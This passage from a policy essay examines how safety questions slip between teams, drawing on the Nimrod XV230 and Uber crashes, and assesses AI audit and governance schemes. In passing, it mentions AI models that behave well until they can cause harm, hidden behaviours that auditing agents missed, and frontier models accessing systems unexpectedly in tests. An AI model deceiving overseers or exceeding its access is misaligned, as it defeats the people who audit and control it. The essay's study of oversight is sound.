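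An authority could reasonably start with capture-recapture, since it takes little more than a careful comparison of two lists. Planting flaws is worth the extra effort where a mistake could kill someone, and where the authority already suspects that a particular kind of question gets lost. Tracing provides the most realistic evidence, but it can be slow. The NTSB took 20 months to adopt its Tempe report, and cars with the same weakness could travel a long way in that time. A developer can trace its own near misses much faster.

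The methods can also supply each other with material. For example, a fault that investigators trace after a crash makes a better planted flaw for the next approval than an invented one.

### Are there enough incidents to learn from?

Catastrophic failures are rare, so an authority that relies on tracing them may have almost nothing to study. This makes it very hard to estimate how often a scheme loses questions. It is less of a problem for finding out how a question was lost, since one crash was enough to show that Uber left its hardest emergencies to a single person.

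Many catastrophes also require several protections to fail together, and each protection fails alone far more often. Suppose a car has three independent protections against hitting a pedestrian, and each fails on one occasion in 100. All three fail together on one occasion in a million, but at least one fails on about 3% of occasions. For every catastrophe, there would be nearly 30,000 lesser failures to trace, if somebody recorded them.

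Uber had plenty of such material. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and encountered jaywalkers, and supervisors had already caught operators using their phones. On the night of the crash, the operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone. If that was her habit, a supervisor could have seen it in a few minutes of video.

Crash statistics would not have helped much. Uber recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents while its cars were driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and none involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. To learn from rare failures, a company has to record near misses, operator takeovers and lapses in supervision, even when nobody gets hurt.

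The objection still holds where no smaller failures would precede a catastrophe. One fault may defeat every protection at once, or an AI model may behave well until it has a chance to do serious harm. Developers then have no near misses to trace and must rely more on planted flaws, even though the investigating agents in Sheshadri and colleagues' study missed most of the hidden behaviours in the hardest models to audit.

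## Giving each question an owner with the power to stop approval

A reviewer who finds a lost question still has to find someone to answer it. Regulators and safety engineers have four main remedies: join all the evidence in one safety case, name an owner for each risk, appoint an independent assessor, or give an outside auditor access to every pillar. A remedy makes the hand-off sound only if the question goes to someone who accepts it, has a method and the information to answer it, and can hold up approval until it is answered.

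The example of the police officer at dusk shows that the remedies help with different conditions. A single safety case puts the simulation team's assumption that the car sees the officer next to the track team's list of daylight tests. A reader can then spot the gap, but nobody has to fill it. A named owner accepts the question but may lack the means to answer it. An independent assessor has no stake in a pass but may check only that the paperwork is complete. An outside auditor can collect information from every team but often can only report on it.

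Britain's Ministry of Defence took the seemingly sensible step of combining a safety case, a project team responsible for hazards and an independent adviser for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft. One Nimrod still caught fire in flight because of a hazard that was already on file.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft in service since 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system to put it out. In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described the crash as the biggest single loss of British service personnel in theatre since the Falklands War.

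Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the independent inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, identifies the most probable cause as fuel that overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay beside one of the tanks and ignited on a very hot air duct. Engineers had created the danger in stages by fitting the duct in about 1969, adding an air-conditioning unit that used it in about 1979, and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

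The ministry had its best chance to notice this between 2001 and 2005, when it had a safety case drawn up for the whole aircraft. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, did the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

### How the project team closed the hazards

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, so the percentages can't be added. Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct, was in both. For many of the open hazards, BAE had written only a vague recommendation for further work, which left the question to whoever read the report.

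BAE then met the project team and QinetiQ in 2004 to hand over its work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave the misleading impression that it had finished the task properly, and deliberately withheld how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

The project team accepted the work and graded the outstanding risks itself. It rated H73 "Tolerable", on what Haddon-Cave called a "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic basis". The team had not read BAE's reports carefully, and it had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case without enough supervision. George Baber, the team's leader, later said that the analysis had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action, as Clifford-Marsh reported for the trade site Army Technology. The low grade therefore ended the team's investigation of the risk, much as Boeing's "major"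 grade had for MCAS.

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* lists several of the mistakes as a warning to others, and they were easy to check. The bay had no system to detect or suppress fires, although the safety case credited it with one. Crews routinely used the duct throughout the flight, but the safety case stated that it was in use only while the engines were starting.

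It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. By 2006, the fleet was having about one such leak a fortnight. If the figure was meant to cover a whole aircraft, a leak that often would have required this many Nimrods in the air day and night:

1,000,000 / (14 × 24) ≈ 3,000

The figure may have been for a single coupling, which would narrow the gap, but the authority still considers it far too optimistic. Mechanics could have corrected the figure from memory, but the people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss did not know the safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to it.

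### What QinetiQ did and did not check

QinetiQ attended the handover meetings and signed off BAE's work without having read any of BAE's reports. It did not check whether BAE had graded the risks properly or supplied evidence that anyone had reduced them. It sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting and never clarified its role. The project team shares the blame for that, since it never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case.

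| Condition | BAE Systems | Project team | QinetiQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the question | Yes, but left it open | Yes, when it graded the open hazards | Unclear, since nobody had settled its role |
| Had a workable method | Inspecting the aircraft and asking its crews | The same, and reading BAE's reports | Reading BAE's reports |
| Had the information | Knew which hazards were open | Had the reports, but also a misleading briefing | Did not read the reports |
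| Could stop the process | Could decline to present the work as complete | Could refuse to accept it | Could refuse to sign it off |

This case is largely about bad work rather than ownership, because the project team did own the question of fire from the duct. The four conditions make a good answer possible, but they don't ensure that anyone reads the reports.

The arrangement did make bad work easy, though. A missing answer can delay approval of a new aircraft, but the Nimrods were already flying, so an open hazard delayed nothing. Acting on one would have meant suspending refuelling or grounding the fleet, and Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway". For a system already in use, an owner needs a stronger power than the right to withhold a signature. For example, a rule could restrict the system automatically on a fixed date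 unless the evidence has arrived.

### Responses and reforms

BAE first said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. QinetiQ wanted time to digest the report and promised to learn from it. The next day, BAE accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, and apologised unreservedly, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). That admission is narrower than Haddon-Cave's finding that BAE had deliberately withheld the number of open hazards.

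Haddon-Cave recalled in a speech at the *Piper 25* conference that the government accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations, many of which were about clarifying responsibility. The government also created the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator. In September 2026, twenty years after the crash, the ministry's equipment organisation, DE&S, still described the review as a driving influence on its safety work (*Remembering Nimrod XV230*, 2026).

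Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to write safety cases itself instead of buying them from contractors, and to call them "risk cases". The name matters in practice because people asked to show that an aircraft is safe will look for documents that support this, while people asked to find risks are more likely to walk round the aircraft. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the ministry's failure to act as an "intelligent customer", one that understands the work it buys well enough to challenge it. Owning a safety case won't help the ministry much if it can't tell whether the case is finished.

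The reforms did not make the single safety case reliable. The Military Aviation Authority concedes in its manual that safety cases were still too often just collections of evidence, with nothing linking the evidence to the claim of safety. The manual also includes a warning from Tim Kelly, who had helped develop modular safety cases, that a diagram can state that all identified hazards are under control and cite the hazard log as proof. On the Nimrod, a reader who checked the log would have found hazards marked "Open".

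Civil aviation does not use one overall safety case. The manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue that their own part is safe. The authority thinks this works because airliners fly in stable and well-understood conditions. That is usually true, but the 737 MAX is a difficult case for this view because Boeing's safety argument relied on the airlines' crews.

The authority also accepted a 2016 recommendation to give its endorsement at key stages of a programme and before a new aircraft joins the military register. This is probably the more useful change for hard questions, because an unanswered question can then delay the endorsement.

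### Who owns a risk under the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, divides responsibility in more detail than any of the other AI arrangements considered here. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code separates four kinds of responsibility for systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

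A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company handles the risks. The executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as research and product development, own those risks and can assign parts of them to the managers below them. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and must not also run research or products. Somebody such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the whole process is adequate, with help from outside assessors where appropriate.

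A company with this structure counts as having met the requirement, but it may choose another that suits it better. It must also give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code also provides a power to stop approval, since a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The company makes that judgement itself, though the European Commission can challenge it.

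If several teams decline a question about cyberattacks, it should fall to the executive who owns that risk, which is an advantage over a scheme that only assigns tasks. But the code assigns responsibility for risks, not for individual questions. It requires every signatory to assess the same four risks that OpenAI's governance framework lists. An executive could own one of them, loss of control, without anyone having decided whether it includes AI agents contacting each other unprompted, which OpenAI did not measure for GPT-6 Astra.

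### What auditors of frontier AI would see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system of outside audits for the leading AI companies. In such an audit, a third party would rigorously check a company's safety and security claims, and its systems and practices, with deep access to non-public information. That access could include model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power and makes decisions, and interviews with staff. How much access an auditor gets would depend on the audit's scope and on which of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) it aims for.

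| Level | What the auditors rely on and examine | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, about the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements, about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
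| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across all the relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception that would matter | Not yet feasible |

The move from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for questions that no single team owns. An auditor who examines one model can confirm that its tests were sound without learning that another team was relying on those tests to cover something else. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake, judging the whole from one part, an abstraction error. They also want auditors to choose their own measures, rather than only confirm the ones the company picked, and to attach conditions to their findings so that a finding lapses when the model changes. These proposals address the conditions about method and information well.

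The Nimrod case suggests some caution about access, however, because a company can give an auditor a great deal of access that the auditor never uses. BAE's concealment of the state of its work sounds like a case for AAL-4, but QinetiQ could have found the open hazards by reading the reports.

The proposal is weaker on who has to answer each question. Individual audits may concentrate on particular subjects, while the auditing "ecosystem as a whole" should cover everything. This doesn't make any particular auditor responsible for a given question. If one firm audits a company's information security and another audits its models, each could reasonably leave it to the other to check whether a model might help somebody steal that model.

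Auditors would not decide on releases either. They would send their full reports to company boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government buyers will give companies reasons to take part, for example through audit requirements in public contracts. A government could make a contract depend on the answer to a particular question, which would give it something close to a power to stop approval, but only for its own purchases. Several people behind the proposal work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the practical difficulties well but would also benefit from more auditing.

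### What the White House accord requires

Six American companies agreed to something similar on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes the commitments as voluntary.

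The September text had no deadlines. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and agreed some, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls

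Each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. By then, each will also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review the company's compliance with the accord. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to monitor the alignment of models in critical areas and "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had accessed systems in much this way during tests in the summer.

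On 6 December, the pledges were still voluntary, and Stan found a deadline for hiring the auditors but none for finishing their work. The companies' minimum standards are due a month after the hiring deadline, so the auditors may start with little more than a roadmap to check these controls against.

A more basic weakness in the wording is that the published terms give the internal team and the external auditor the same task, monitoring model safety, without dividing it between them. Each could in good faith leave a hard question to the other. Neither has a stated power to delay a release. The board committee's role is to check compliance with the accord, and a company could comply while releasing a dangerous model.

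The accord could still become more than this. When the companies signed it, the White House was considering making it binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The companies may also give their auditors better terms than those in the accord, though the first contracts will probably be modest because a month is a short time to negotiate access to a company's most closely guarded information.

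### Who answers a question that everyone has declined?

| Arrangement | Who has to answer | What that person or body can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nimrod safety case | The project team, which took over the open hazards | It could refuse to accept the safety case, but the aircraft kept flying |
| EU code of practice | The executive who owns the risk, if the question clearly belongs to one | A model whose risks the company judges unacceptable |
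| Frontier AI auditing | Nobody named, since auditors examine the company's answers | Nothing directly |
| White House accord | Nobody named | Nothing stated |

None of the three AI arrangements has an explicit rule for questions that several pillars have declined. A short rule could make whoever signs the approval the owner of any question that nobody else has accepted. That person could answer it, send it back to a team that can, or record that the risk is acceptable and why.

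The rule only works for questions that somebody has written down, so the signatory would need something like a register of each team's assumptions. Objections to the rule start with how much responsibility it gives one person.

### The trouble with a single owner

Giving the decision to one owner can reduce the benefit of having several views. Suppose two teams each notice a particular kind of danger half the time, independently of each other. At least one team notices it 75% of the time, so if either can stop approval, they catch 75% of such dangers. If only a single owner can stop approval, and that owner wrongly dismisses one sound warning in five, the share caught falls to 60% (0.75 × 0.8).

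An owner can also reduce the number of safe systems held up by false alarms. If each team objects to 10% of safe systems and either can stop approval, together they hold up 19% (1 − 0.9²). An owner who dismisses half of these false alarms cuts that to 9.5%. This may be a good trade for a delayed software feature, but it is a poor one where the danger could kill people. A sensible compromise is to let the owner decide but send the teams' objections, unedited, to the authority or the board. This would also provide a way to complain about the owner, which engineers lacked in NASA's plan for an Independent Technical Authority.

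Naming an owner also does not require replacing the teams. In the experiments with AI agents, the best results came from putting one coder in charge of the finished program's safety and adding a written specification, while the others kept working on their own parts.

An owner can also become a bottleneck. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Nimrod review, reports that the Nimrod team leader's job during these years was described to the review as "awesome". Besides looking after the safety case, Baber had to support operations in Afghanistan and Iraq, keep old aircraft flying because their replacements were late, and deliver savings and reorganisations. He told the review that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of senior officers above him. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained his failures but did not excuse them.

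Simple queueing theory shows how suddenly this kind of overload can arrive. If questions come in at random at an average rate of λ a week, and the owner can deal with an average of μ a week, taking a varying time over each, the average time from arrival to answer is:

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

An owner who can handle ten questions a week answers each in an average of a fifth of a week when five arrive weekly, a full week when nine arrive, and five weeks when 9.8 arrive. Close to the limit, even a little more work causes long delays, and an owner with a deadline will be tempted to mark questions as tolerable to clear the queue. Delegation helps if the person who receives the question has the skill and time to answer it, but the Nimrod team did not ensure this. Sending only serious questions to the top also helps. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases tend to give trivial hazards as much attention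 as catastrophic ones.

Capture is harder to prevent. An owner inside an organisation usually has other goals, and the organisation decides which of them lead to promotion. The part of the ministry that looked after the Nimrod was trying to cut its costs by 20%. One former senior officer told the review that, by 2004, "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. The EU code creates a similar risk by giving ownership to the executives who run research and products. Their authority to change a model is a strong reason to choose them, but they also want to release it. The separate monitoring executive is a reasonable safeguard as long as the board listens to that person.

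### Auditors as another place to pass questions

Outside auditors have their own conflict of interest, because the company they examine usually pays them. Brundage and colleagues would standardise auditors' terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, make auditors disclose their financial relationships, and require a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

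Adding an auditor, even an honest one, may make the other parties less careful. The Nimrod project team had an independent adviser to rely on, and the adviser had a manufacturer, BAE, that appeared to have finished the job. Haddon-Cave found that BAE's misleading account gave both the team and the adviser a false sense of security. An outside signature can also reassure people who never find out what it covers.

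Auditors, too, often check only the paperwork. The Military Aviation Authority quotes a former railway inspector, Major Holden, who complained that audits "chase paper trails" and seldom assess whether the safety case itself is adequate. Checking that a company followed its procedure is quicker and easier to defend than judging whether the procedure could have found the problem. If an auditor does only the first and the company believes it has paid for both, nobody takes responsibility for the harder question.

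This is a reason to write the auditor's contract carefully rather than do without auditors. The contract can require a list of everything the auditor did not examine, naming the person at the company responsible for each item. The company can agree not to release the model until those people have replied. QinetiQ would have had to put BAE's reports, which it did not examine, at the top of such a list.
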